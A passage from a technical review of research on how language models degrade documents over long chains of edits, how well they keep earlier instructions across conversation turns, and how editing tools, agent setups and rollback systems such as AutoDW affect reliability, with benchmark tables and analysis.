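| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 35.5% | 14% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 73.1% | 19.2% | 4% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | under 1% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3% | 10.0% | under 1% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. The models rewrote the full document for each edit, and nobody checked it between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test.

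Laban and colleagues stress that a short test doesn't always predict the result of a long one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten. Such cases are exceptions, because the rank correlation between scores after one round trip and after ten is 0.97, which means that both rank the models in nearly the same order. A single round trip is a much poorer guide to how much damage to expect, since a loss that looks tolerable at 6% can reach 28% after ten.

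After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98% on Python programs, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for this kind of delegated work. Python was the only kind of document for which most models reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it for 11 of the 52 kinds. More than 80% of all combinations of model and document kind ended with a score of 80% or less.

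The Python result does not necessarily contradict the coding experiments in the previous section, where agents' programs deteriorated badly over a series of tasks. Those agents had to keep adding features to whole software projects, while here each program is a few thousand tokens long and the model only has to restore the original version.

Other features of the documents had smaller effects. In single round trips by GPT 5.2, documents with many repeated phrases lost less than others, and documents that read like ordinary prose lost more, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Documents with more numbers and punctuation also lost slightly less. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, repeated strings of symbols made copying harder, which is a worry for tagged documents. The result for repeated phrases offers some reassurance, but the repetition in DELEGATE-52 is more ordinary,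 such as field names that recur in every record, and may help a model follow the document's structure. A meeting transcript has repeated tags but also a lot of prose, so this comparison doesn't show whether it would lose more or less than other documents.

All 19 models were available by April 2026. There seem to be no published results on this test for newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which did best in Park and colleagues' test of Word editing. Scores were also rising quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%.

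### Why the damage slows down

All 19 models kept more of their score after ten round trips than they would have if every round trip had lost the same share as the first. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip. At that rate it would have had about 56% left after ten (0.943^10), but it had 71.5%. It lost 4.0% of the remaining score in the fourth round trip and 0.8% in the tenth.

One likely reason is a mixture of easy and hard tasks like the one Zhao describes. Suppose 60% of documents never lose anything and the other 40% lose 14% of their remaining score in every round trip. The average is then about 94% after one round trip and 69% after ten, close to what GPT 5.4 achieved. The decline slows because the hard documents have less and less left to lose. Some documents do lose almost nothing, as the Python programs show.

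The later round trips also repeat earlier edits, because most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits and the simulation goes through the same pairs again in a new order. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of this repetition on one environment for each of 50 kinds of document. In one set of runs, the model went through all of an environment's edits in turn, as in the main experiment. In the other, it did and undid a single edit ten times, and the researchers averaged the results over all the edits.

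| Model | Varied edits, after 20 | One edit repeated, after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 66.9% | 87.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 56.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT 4.1 | 51.4% | 73.9% |

(The paper's text gives 88.5% for GPT 5.4 with one edit repeated, but in its table that is the score after 16 edits.)

Both sets of runs used the same edits overall, and scores after the first round trip were similar. When GPT 5.4 repeated one edit, it lost 6.0 points on the first round trip and only 6.9 over the next nine. With varied edits, it lost 27.8 points over those nine. An edit therefore seems to do much of its damage the first time. This makes sense if different kinds of edits tend to damage different content. A model that splits a ledger might lose the few payments that fit no category, and splitting the ledger again can't lose them a second time, but converting the currency puts other content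 at risk.

The varied runs are the better guide for someone who asks a model to split a section, then move a tag, then merge two sections. Models also score lower on these runs, and Laban and colleagues expect that scores would be lower still if every environment had at least ten different edits.

But repetition can't account for the whole slowdown. GPT 5.4's losses were already shrinking over the first four round trips, before any edit was repeated. An average environment has about seven pairs of edits. If each pair reduced the remaining score by 5.7% the first time it was used, the score would be about 66% after all seven. GPT 5.4's score was still 74.6% at that point.

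Later edits may also lower the score less once a document is damaged. Earlier errors can remove the content that an instruction refers to, as when the user asks to merge sections 4 and 5 of the transcript and there is no section 5. Among round trips scoring under 20%, GPT 5.4, acting as a judge, put 8% of the edits in this category. If the model responds by changing little, the score falls little. When a model garbles an entry that was already wrong, the score may not fall at all.

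These results offer some evidence on whether old errors make a model handle new requests worse, which the chained tests of editing left open. The order of the edits is shuffled, so the first round trip shows how well a model does a typical edit on an undamaged document, much as a reset run would. If inherited errors generally had a strong tendency to cause new ones, the loss per round trip should grow, but it shrinks. However, the mixture of easy and hard documents could hide such a tendency, as could the repeated edits, and only a proper reset run could rule that out.

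### A few large losses

Average scores decline smoothly, but individual documents decline much less evenly. Laban and colleagues found that round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points account for 81% to 97% of all points lost, depending on the model. Most other round trips change the document little or not at all.

The table below gives the figures for six of the models. The last two columns show the average number of points a document lost over all ten round trips.

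| Model | Documents with at least one large loss | Points lost in large losses | Points lost in smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55.2% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT 5 | 71.5% | 51.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.5% | 49.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT 4o | 96.4% | 89.6 | 4.1 |

Each of the 19 models lost between 3 and 8 points to smaller mistakes. The differences between models come from how often they make a large mistake. This comparison understates the effect of small mistakes for the weakest models, because a document that has already lost 90 points has few left to lose. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT 5.4 comes mostly from the difference in points lost to large mistakes.

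Few of GPT 5.4's documents scored near its average of 71.5%. In 45% of its runs, no single round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more. The remaining runs lost an average of about 48 points each in drops of that size. A user who delegates 20 edits to a model like this is likely to get back either a document in fairly good condition or one that has lost about half its score.

The risk of a first large loss also falls over time. GPT 5.4 had a large loss during the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If that rate had held, 78% of runs would have had at least one after ten round trips, but 55% did. Different levels of difficulty and repeated edits can explain this too.

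GPT 5.4's losses add up to 32.7 points per document, but its score ended only 28.5 points down, so documents must have regained about 4 points along the way. For example, the model might convert a ledger to euros and then fail to convert it back, which makes every amount wrong and sharply lowers the score. When the same pair of edits is repeated, the model may convert the ledger back correctly and restore the amounts.

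The same example suggests that so much is lost at once because a single mistake can affect the whole document. A wrong decision about the currency affects every entry, just as a wrong decision about numbering can affect every section after a split.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and 100 edits

Laban and colleagues measured the effect of length by taking five documents of about 10,000 tokens (a ledger, a calendar, a playlist, a satellite list and a spreadsheet) and removing entries to make shorter versions. GPT 5.4 then made the same six pairs of edits on every version, with no irrelevant files present.

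| Length in tokens | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

With only five documents of each length, the first column is too erratic to show much. After 20 edits, longer documents clearly score lower. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten.

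Laban and colleagues correctly conclude that document length and the number of edits multiply each other's effect, but this would happen even if each document lost content at a constant rate per round trip, with a slightly higher rate for longer documents. At constant rates, a difference of 0.7 points after the first round trip would grow to between 4 and 5 points after the tenth. The difference for GPT 5.4 was a little smaller.

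The transcript of a two-hour meeting contains about 18,000 words at an ordinary speaking rate, more than twice the length of the largest document in this test. The test doesn't show whether the losses keep growing at the same rate beyond 10,000 tokens, but its results give no reason to expect the growth to stop.

Irrelevant files also lowered scores, and the effect grew as the chain of edits got longer. In the main experiment, every session included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of material on the same topic that the edits didn't need. The researchers had checked that none of it could be confused with the documents to be edited. Without this material, scores after 20 edits rose from 71.5% to 77.8% for GPT 5.4, from 66.1% to 74.5% for GPT 5.2, from 60.5% to 67.0% for GPT 5.1 and from 49.5% to 52.3% for GPT 4.1. After one round trip, the gain was at most 3.3 points, and GPT 4.1 scored slightly lower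 without the extra files.

In Serval's experiment, irrelevant text disrupted a small model's counting. The effect here is milder and appears in much stronger models. It matters in practice because people often attach a whole folder when their request concerns one file. In this test, leaving out the rest of the folder would have reduced GPT 5.4's total loss by about a fifth.

The researchers also extended the chains to 100 edits for four models. GPT 5.4 fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100, and GPT 4.1 from 49.3% to 33.3%. No environment has more than ten pairs of edits, so the last 40 round trips were all repeats. GPT 5.4 lost about a third of a point per round trip over those 40, compared with 2.7 points over each of the first ten, so repeating familiar edits still does some new damage even after dozens of rounds.

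### Deleted and corrupted content

A document can lose points because content is missing or because content is present but wrong. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the entries in a ledger or the ingredients in a recipe. Let *c* be the number of elements after a round trip divided by the number before it, or 1 if the number has grown, and let *s* be the reconstruction score. Then

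deletion = 1 − *c*

corruption = *c* − *s*

and the two add up to the total loss, 1 − *s*. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 entries and a score of 70%, then 10 points of the loss are deletion and 20 are corruption. The method works only where the number of elements means something, which the researchers judged to be the case for 38 of the 52 kinds of document.

Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for the weaker models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The better models lose much less overall, but a larger share of their errors is hard to notice. A user will probably notice if a ledger comes back at half its length, but may miss some wrong amounts in a ledger that has the right number of entries.

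In a separate analysis, the researchers gave individual failures one of 11 labels. Two of these, lost content and output that breaks off early, count as deletion. The other nine count as corruption:

- invented content
- changed structure
- a reverse edit that the model skipped
- syntax errors
- arithmetic errors
- duplicated content
- changed order
- a template filled in where real content should be
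- other errors

By this method, deletion accounted for 35% of failures overall, ranging from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Chat. The gap between models is much narrower than in the element counts. Each failure gets one label, however much content it affects, so a weak model whose output often breaks off halfway would have a modest share of deletion failures but a very large share of deleted content.

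The labels "changed structure" and "duplicated content" are the closest matches for a dropped split and a duplicated tag, respectively. Laban and colleagues report only the totals for the two groups, so their results don't show how common either label is.

The element count can also misclassify these errors, because a duplicated element can offset a deleted one in the same round trip. For example, if a round trip removes the hiring section from the five-section transcript but writes out the questions section twice, there are still five sections, so *c* is 1 and deletion is zero. The formula then attributes the entire loss to corruption, although a whole section is missing.

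A dropped split causes the opposite mistake. If the model joins the hiring section to the budget section and keeps every sentence, the number of sections falls from five to four. The formula then counts this as a deletion, even though only a section boundary is missing.

It is uncertain how much this distorts the published shares. For Claude Opus 4.6, the labels and the element counts give similar shares for deletion, and errors that cancel each other out don't affect the labels. This suggests that hidden deletions aren't a large part of the model's losses, but the two methods measure different things, so their agreement could be a coincidence.

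## Conversation tests: whether earlier instructions still hold after later ones

Some instructions apply to every later version of a document. For example, a user might begin by telling the model that every section of a transcript must have exactly one topic tag. Most structural edits can break this rule. Splitting a section leaves one of the new sections without a tag, and merging two sections leaves one section with two tags. A user who asks for a merge probably won't repeat the rule, so the model has to apply it unprompted.

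In a conversation test, the model receives the whole history, including the original rule, whereas in DELEGATE-52 only the document carried over. Two of the tests below come fairly close to document editing because the model revises the same work over several turns, a research proposal in one and a program in the other. The rest mostly require new answers or solutions to short problems, so they are relevant to document editing only by analogy. None of the tests requires the model to split, merge or renumber sections.

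### How long a rule lasts

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured how well 11 models keep to a rule over 50 turns. They collected 1,446 rules from real chatbot conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", leaving out those that models tend to follow anyway and those that judges couldn't agree on. A simulated user asked 50 everyday questions, and a language model checked each answer against every rule in force. The researchers ran the questions of 200 simulated users under seven schedules of rules, for a total of 1,400 conversations.

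| Rules | Average drop in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, given at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three rules, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure for a single rule is a drop of more than 11%, which matches the result for the best of the 11 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average drop is more than twice as large. The other ten models have downloadable weights, and none of the 11 was among the strongest available in 2026.

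The 63% drop overstates how much less reliably the model follows a rule as the conversation goes on, because it has one rule to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50. A fairer comparison is with conversations that had all three rules from the start. Accuracy was lower when the rules were added in stages, and the gap appeared as soon as the third rule was added. So three rules seem harder to follow when they are spread over a conversation.

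In two further schedules, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, then often fell faster than it had at the beginning. A model can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but the instruction seems to lose its effect sooner. Repeating the one-tag rule when asking for two sections to be merged might therefore help, although *SEQUOR* tested new rules, not repeated ones.

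Two features of the test could make the models look worse than they are. The judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers that followed a rule. If those mistakes are independent, an answer that follows three rules passes only 69% of the time. This lowers the scores for three rules, but it doesn't explain why accuracy falls when the number of rules stays the same. Also, when a conversation grew too long for a model, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the rule itself. That can't explain the result for random changes, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old.

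### Forgetting a rule and breaking one that the model can still state

A model may break a rule because it has lost track of it, or it may fail to apply a rule that it could still recite. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a test that distinguishes these two failures. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm requirements and a few forbidden moves. Over six turns, the user asked for changes such as a more novel idea, a stronger design or one more component. After each of the first five turns, the software asked the model to restate the brief in a copy of the conversation, so the answers never entered the main one.

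The models restated the briefs with 97% accuracy on average, and every restatement at turn 5 that wasn't cut off was at least 80% accurate. But many of the final proposals didn't meet the requirements. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share that failed to meet them despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

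These rates overstate the damage. A proposal counts as a failure even if it only stretches one requirement, and 91% of the failures that Opus found were of this kind. Some proposals also fell short even when written in a single turn. With Opus as the judge, nearly all proposals scored 3 or 4 out of 4 for adherence, so the published averages imply that about 22% of single-turn proposals missed full marks, compared with roughly 42% to 51% after the six turns. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, at least 65% of single-turn proposals missed full marks, so later turns can't account for most of the high failure rates it found.

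The clearest evidence of harm from later requests comes from human raters, who didn't know which model had written a proposal or under what conditions. They found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those revised under pressure.

The content of the requests mattered more than the number of turns. When the user only wrote "Continue", adherence scores stayed about a third of a point higher than when the user pressed for improvements. GPT-5.4 lost only 0.01 points under this pressure, with Opus as the judge. Kruthof also had the models reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4, which reduced failures for some models but not others.

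This is probably the conversation test closest to a user revising a report in a chat. "Add one more component" can push a study past its size limit, much as a merge can break the one-tag rule. The brief was still in the conversation when the models restated it, so the test shows that they could find and repeat the requirements, not that they had remembered them. A correct answer to "what were my rules?" is weak evidence that the document follows them, so counting the tags is a better check for a user.

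Kawada's test, which has almost the same name (DRIFT-Bench), uses scheduling, seating and logic problems. It separates a different pair of failures, contradictions within the list of constraints and answers that violate a consistent list. Almost all the errors that remained after a repair step were of the second kind. Kawada calls such violations forgetting, but the prompt contained the list from earlier turns, so the models were closer to Kruthof's, which broke rules they could still state. Contradictions were rare partly because every problem has a solution at every turn, so the list can contradict itself only if the system records a constraint wrongly.

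Accuracy in this test fell with each turn, from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10 for gpt-oss-120b and from 72% to 6% for Qwen3-8B. Each turn adds one to three constraints, and the answer must satisfy all those given so far, so turn 10 has about ten times as many as turn 1. If the constraints were independent and each kept the same chance of being satisfied, accuracy at turn 10 would be 48% for gpt-oss-120b (0.93^10) and 4% for Qwen3-8B (0.72^10). The growing number of constraints therefore accounts for most of the decline, and the results give little sign that older constraints became harder to satisfy. *SEQUOR*'s results for a single rule are better evidence on that question, because the number of rules stayed at one.

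The repair step worked much better for omissions than for violations. Qwen3-8B ended up with a correct answer 65.5% of the time after the software reported that something was missing, but only 4.0% of the time after it reported a conflict with the list. For the larger gpt-oss-20b, the rate after a conflict report was 33.3%. The conflict reports didn't identify which constraint the answer had broken, so a user who sees two topic tags in one section may get a better result by naming the section than by telling the model it broke a rule.

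### Refining an answer and returning to an earlier one

*StructFlowBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six relations between later and earlier requests, and tests 13 models on 155 short conversations. The scores measure how often the judge, GPT-4o, decided that a response fitted the intended relation.

| Relation | What the user does | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | Builds on the previous turn | 99% | 91% |
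| Refinement | Changes or clarifies the previous request | 80% | 59% |
| Recall | Refers to something two or more turns back | 100% | 78% |
| Expansion | Explores parts of an earlier topic | 92% | 82% |
| Summary | Asks for several earlier turns in one text | 100% | 71% |
| Unrelated | Starts a new topic | not scored | not scored |

All these relations except the last can occur in an editing session. After the split in Request 1, for example, "now move the tag" is a follow-up, and "start the new section one sentence later" is a refinement. After the merge in Request 3, "use the title that section 5 had before" is a recall.

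Refinement was the hardest relation for every model. In one example, a user asks for a 200-word summary and then for more specific recommendations and a cost-benefit analysis. Qwen2.5-14B's first summary was 197 words, but its revision exceeded the limit at 217. Li and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty telling a refinement, where most earlier requirements still apply, from a follow-up. The judge gave one verdict on the relation as a whole, so the best model's 80% score isn't the share of earlier requirements it kept.

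The models answered each turn from a prepared history with good earlier answers, so this is in effect a reset run. Their difficulty with refinement therefore can't come from their own earlier mistakes in the conversation. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the best already scored close to the maximum on most other measures.

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark designed so that newer models would not outgrow it so quickly. A simulated user adds, changes and withdraws requirements, switches topics and sometimes returns to an old one. The user loses patience and the conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3 Pro lasted 16.4 turns, and Mistral Large 3 lasted 7.9, the fewest of the ten models.

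Failures tended to come in groups. GPT-5 failed 27% of its turns. If those failures were independent, three in a row would take about 68 turns on average, but its conversations ended after 19. After a failed turn, it succeeded on the next one only 29% of the time. That figure is somewhat too low because every conversation has to end with three failures in a row.

Earlier failures may have confused the models, but a simpler explanation is that the models couldn't meet some of the requirements. They did worst on those that involve tracking words or characters throughout an answer, and a model that can't do this will fail every turn until the user changes the requirement. Similarly, a model that can't keep section numbers consistent will probably get them wrong after every split, whereas one that overlooked a single reference may well correct it at the next turn.

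### One instruction per turn or all at once

*SEQUOR*'s models did worse when rules arrived in stages, but *SWE-IF* found the opposite for code. It attached five instructions, such as a maximum line length or a documentation style, to each of 2,195 programming problems. In one setting, the model received the problem and all five instructions together. In the other, it solved the problem first and then received one instruction per turn. Programs checked whether the final code followed the instructions and still worked.

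The table shows results for seven leading models from mid-2025. In each cell, the first figure is the result when all instructions were given at once, and the second is the result when they were given one per turn. "Function lost" is the percentage by which the pass rate fell compared with the same problems given without instructions, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Model | Practical tasks: all five followed | Practical tasks: function lost | Contest problems: all five followed | Contest problems: function lost |
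|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% → 49% | 1.9% → 5.5% | 41% → 50% | 6.8% → 9.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 47% → 42% | −2.1% → 3.8% | 35% → 44% | 9.0% → 2.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35% → 43% | 0.5% → 5.4% | 29% → 45% | 9.0% → 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% → 34% | 1.4% → 5.0% | 30% → 33% | 2.5% → 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% → 22% | 2.4% → 3.7% | 17% → 18% | 6.7% → 3.7% |
| o4-mini | 41% → 42% | 9.6% → 8.1% | 27% → 33% | 12.3% → 15.9% |
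| Kimi K2 | 30% → 44% | 2.0% → 6.1% | 12% → 28% | 16.4% → 12.8% |

Across all 31 models tested, giving one instruction per turn raised the share of tasks in which the model followed all five instructions by 3 to 4.5 percentage points on practical tasks and by about 8 on contest problems. But the average loss of function on practical tasks also rose, from 5.8% to 9.3%. It rose slightly on contest problems too, although it fell for five of the seven models in the table.

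On practical tasks, GPT-5 followed all five instructions in 14 percentage points more of the tasks, while the share of programs that worked was 44.0% instead of 45.6%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on the user, since a program that doesn't work may be useless however well it follows the style rules.

The researchers suggest that a model given all the instructions at once tends to preserve the overall correctness of the code, while separate turns allow targeted revisions. Each revision can also break something, which is consistent with the loss of function. However, separate turns give the model six passes over its code instead of one, and some of the gain may come from the extra passes. A model that received all five instructions at once might improve as much if it then had five turns to check its work.

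Even in this test, models followed older instructions less well. They followed the last instruction best when given one per turn, but the first one best when given all five together.

The results conflict with *SEQUOR*'s, probably because the models had to produce different things. In *SWE-IF*, models edit a program, so long lines that a model has shortened stay short unless a later edit changes them. In *SEQUOR*, models write a new answer every turn and have to apply every rule again. *SWE-IF* also has six turns, while *SEQUOR* has 50.

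A series of one-off edits to a document resembles *SWE-IF*, since a correctly split section stays split even if the model never refers to that request again. The one-tag rule is more like the rules in *SEQUOR*, because every later split or merge creates a new place where the model has to apply it.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that arrive in pieces, whereas those in *SWE-IF* are complete when they arrive. The researchers split 600 complete requests for code, database queries, calculations and other short tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Average scores for the 15 models were 39% lower than with the original requests. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the requests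 caused little of the loss.

Similarly, a user editing a document might write "split section 2" and explain only in the next message that the new section should start at the topic tag. By then, the model may already have split the section somewhere else and would have to undo that split before making the right one.

The study found that models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied too heavily on those early answers. Their consistency suffered more than their best results. Scores in the top tenth of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same request more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two pieces caused the same problem.

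Repeating the request helped, but not completely. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the request came in pieces, 65.3% when the user repeated all the pieces so far at every turn, and 76.6% when the user restated the whole request in a final message. It scored 90.9% when that final message was the only one, so the earlier conversation lowered the score by about 14 points even though the model had the same information. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements in one message and start a new conversation. For an editing session, that would also mean going back to the last correct version of the document, because a new conversation can't undo earlier editing errors.

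There was no such loss on a translation task in which the user supplied two more sentences of a document at each turn. GPT-4o scored 40.9 on BLEU, compared with 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, so the model never had to revise its work. The same distinction between adding and revising helps explain why one instruction per turn could work well in *SWE-IF*. Spreading a request over several turns seems to do the most harm when later messages change what the earlier ones should have produced.

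Newer models still show the effect. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports on a retest by Laban's team. The loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found similar losses in question answering, with and without a search for relevant documents, and the highest-scoring models weren't always the most robust.

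Training can remove much of the loss, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for the whole request before answering, and then to answer as they would if it had arrived in a single turn. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on requests split across turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

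## Editing tools and checks, in experiments and in use

In the long simulations of DELEGATE-52, the models wrote out each document in full at every edit. Tools that let a model change one passage and leave the rest alone ought to help. To test this, Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files, running Python code and declaring a task finished. All four models scored lower with the tools than without them:

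| Model | After 2 edits, without → with tools | After 20 edits, without → with tools | Edits made only by writing out files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% → 89.2% | 71.5% → 68.3% | 49% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% → 90.7% | 66.1% → 63.4% | 47% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% → 83.2% | 60.5% → 52.1% | 81% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% → 84.4% | 49.5% → 40.4% | 75% |

The average gap was nearly 5 points after the first round trip and about 6 points after 20 edits. GPT 5.4's gap narrowed from 5.1 points to 3.2 over the same period, so the tools didn't make its damage build up faster.

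The experiment is weak evidence about search-and-replace, because the models had no tool for it. The writing tool takes the complete contents of a file, so using it meant rewriting the whole file. A model had to write a Python script to change a single passage. GPT 5.4 relied on scripts alone for 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for 10%. The two models that wrote out files most often were also the ones whose performance dropped the most when they had tools, but with only four models this could be chance.

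One of two explanations Laban and colleagues offer for the result is that the benchmark leaves out tasks a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. By contrast, to split a ledger by type of expense, a model has to read each entry and decide where it belongs. Nearly every line moves, so replacing passages one at a time would save little copying.

The other explanation, that models do worse with long inputs, is less convincing. Models processed two to five times as many input tokens with tools as without them, but that total adds up the input of every step. GPT 5.4 used 2.1 times as many and made about eight tool calls per edit. If each call was a separate step, its average step had only about a quarter as much input as the single step in a run without tools.

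The runs with tools even had an advantage, because the models saw only the names of the irrelevant files and opened between 7% and 22% of them. Without tools, they received the full text of every irrelevant file. When the researchers removed those files, GPT 5.4 scored 77.8% without tools, so a comparison on equal terms might show a gap of more than 3 points.

### Stronger setups

In a May 2026 clarification of the study, Microsoft said the tool setup was simplified and didn't represent production systems. It said production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, software that coordinates the work, and tools built for a particular field, but the note gives no measurements of a system that does this.

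*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the setup matters. It tested the same models in several setups on 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The simplest setup gave the model a fixed set of document functions. Another gave it a command line, where it could write and run its own programs. The others used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, with or without written guides to each file format. A program checked each finished file for the requested change and for damage to other specified parts.

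The table shows the share of tasks that five of the models passed. The coding agent is Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the others.

| Model | Document functions | Command line | Coding agent | Coding agent with guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.8% | 52.4% | 64.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9% | 45.2% | 63.8% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 41.9% | 55.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
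| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.5% | 47.6% | 38.6% | 42.4% |

These results support Microsoft's point that a basic setup can make a model look much worse than it is. GPT-5.5 passed almost five times as many tasks in Codex as with the document functions. But the best combination still failed a third of the tasks, and tools built for documents did worst. The written guides helped some models and hurt others.

Tasks in which one change affects many others were especially hard. Across all models and setups, agents passed 43% of Excel tasks that combined a few edits, but only 6% of longer Excel workflows. Spreadsheet formulas refer to cells by position, much as a sentence in a report refers to a section by number. On single edits, the agents reordered, inserted and deleted fairly reliably but had trouble changing heading levels.

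The agents could open the finished file to check their work, but the most common kind of failure was a plausible-looking file that broke a specific requirement, such as a cell with a typed number where the task called for a formula. Jiang and colleagues found that agents often read a file back without checking the relevant property.

Newer systems do better on some tests. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 84% of the combined requests in the Word test by Park and colleagues. But both that test and *DocOps* score one request at a time. No published test seems to have run the 20-edit chains of DELEGATE-52 in a production agent, which would test Microsoft's reply directly.

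### What the rules of editing tools block

Coding agents have the easiest editing rules to examine because their makers document them. Anthropic's Claude Code edits by search-and-replace. Like the company's text editor tool, it normally requires exactly one match, but the model can ask it to replace every match.

Replacing every match is risky when renumbering. Suppose a model makes room for the hiring section in the original transcript by first changing every id of 3 to 4. The office move and the questions now both have id 4. If the model next changes every 4 to 5, both sections end up with id 5. The tool accepts both steps because they are set to replace every match. The one-match rule would have stopped the second step.

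Claude Code also requires older models to read a file before editing it, but newer models can edit some files without reading them first. If a file has changed since the model last read it, an edit still goes through when the passage it quotes matches the current text in exactly one place. The tool then reports the other changes to the model. So if a user makes corrections between requests, an edit the model planned under the old numbering can still match and go through.

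The editing tools in Roo Code, another coding agent, follow different rules. One compares the number of matches with the number the model specified (one by default) and returns an error if they differ. If the model specifies three matches for "section 3" and the report has four, the edit fails, which signals that the model may have overlooked one. A second tool replaces only the first match unless told otherwise, and a third accepts approximate matches.

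A request such as the split in Request 1 needs several replacements, and tools differ in what they do when one fails. matrixcode, a small open-source agent, applies a list of replacements in order, and each must match exactly once in the text produced by the earlier ones. If any fails, the file stays as it was. A similar tool, documented in open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.tool.multiedit*, saves the file if at least one replacement succeeded, so it can leave a renumbering half done. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documentation leaves the choice to developers, and tells them to report failed patches to the model so that it can try again.

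| Rule | Error it blocks | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation must match exactly | An edit based on a passage the model misremembers | Wrong replacement text |
| The quotation must match only once | A change to the wrong copy of a repeated passage | A place the model never quoted |
| The number of matches must equal the number expected | A miscount of identical passages | A reference in other words, such as "the next section" |
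| Either all replacements succeed or none do | A half-finished list of changes | A change missing from the list |

Even the strictest of these rules can't catch a place that the model never names, such as an overlooked cross-reference.

For Jupyter notebooks, which consist of separate cells of code and text, Claude Code selects the cell to change by a permanent identifier instead of by quoting its text. The same method would suit long reports if each section had a permanent identifier as well as its visible number. Splitting a section would then create one new identifier and leave the others unchanged, and software could work out the visible numbers.

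### Planning one operation at a time and undoing failures

A system can also check the result of each edit before it goes on to the next. Zhang, Ye and colleagues, in *Automating Complex Document Workflows via Stepwise and Rollback-Enabled Operation Orchestration*, built a system of this kind for Word documents and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. The system, AutoDW, works as follows:

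1. A language model reads the user's instruction and the current state of the document, and writes the next small step.
2. The model picks one of 74 document functions to carry out that step, and the software runs it.
3. The software lists what changed in the document, including its text, tables, styles and links.
4. A language model judges whether the change fits the step.
5. If it doesn't, AutoDW retries the same function with different settings. If that fails too, it tries another function.

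In one example, the user wants column headers in a table. The model first merges some cells by mistake, and a second attempt with different settings doesn't help. AutoDW then switches to the function that adds headers. After one switch, AutoDW accepts the result even if it is still wrong. It also accepts any result the judge is unsure about.

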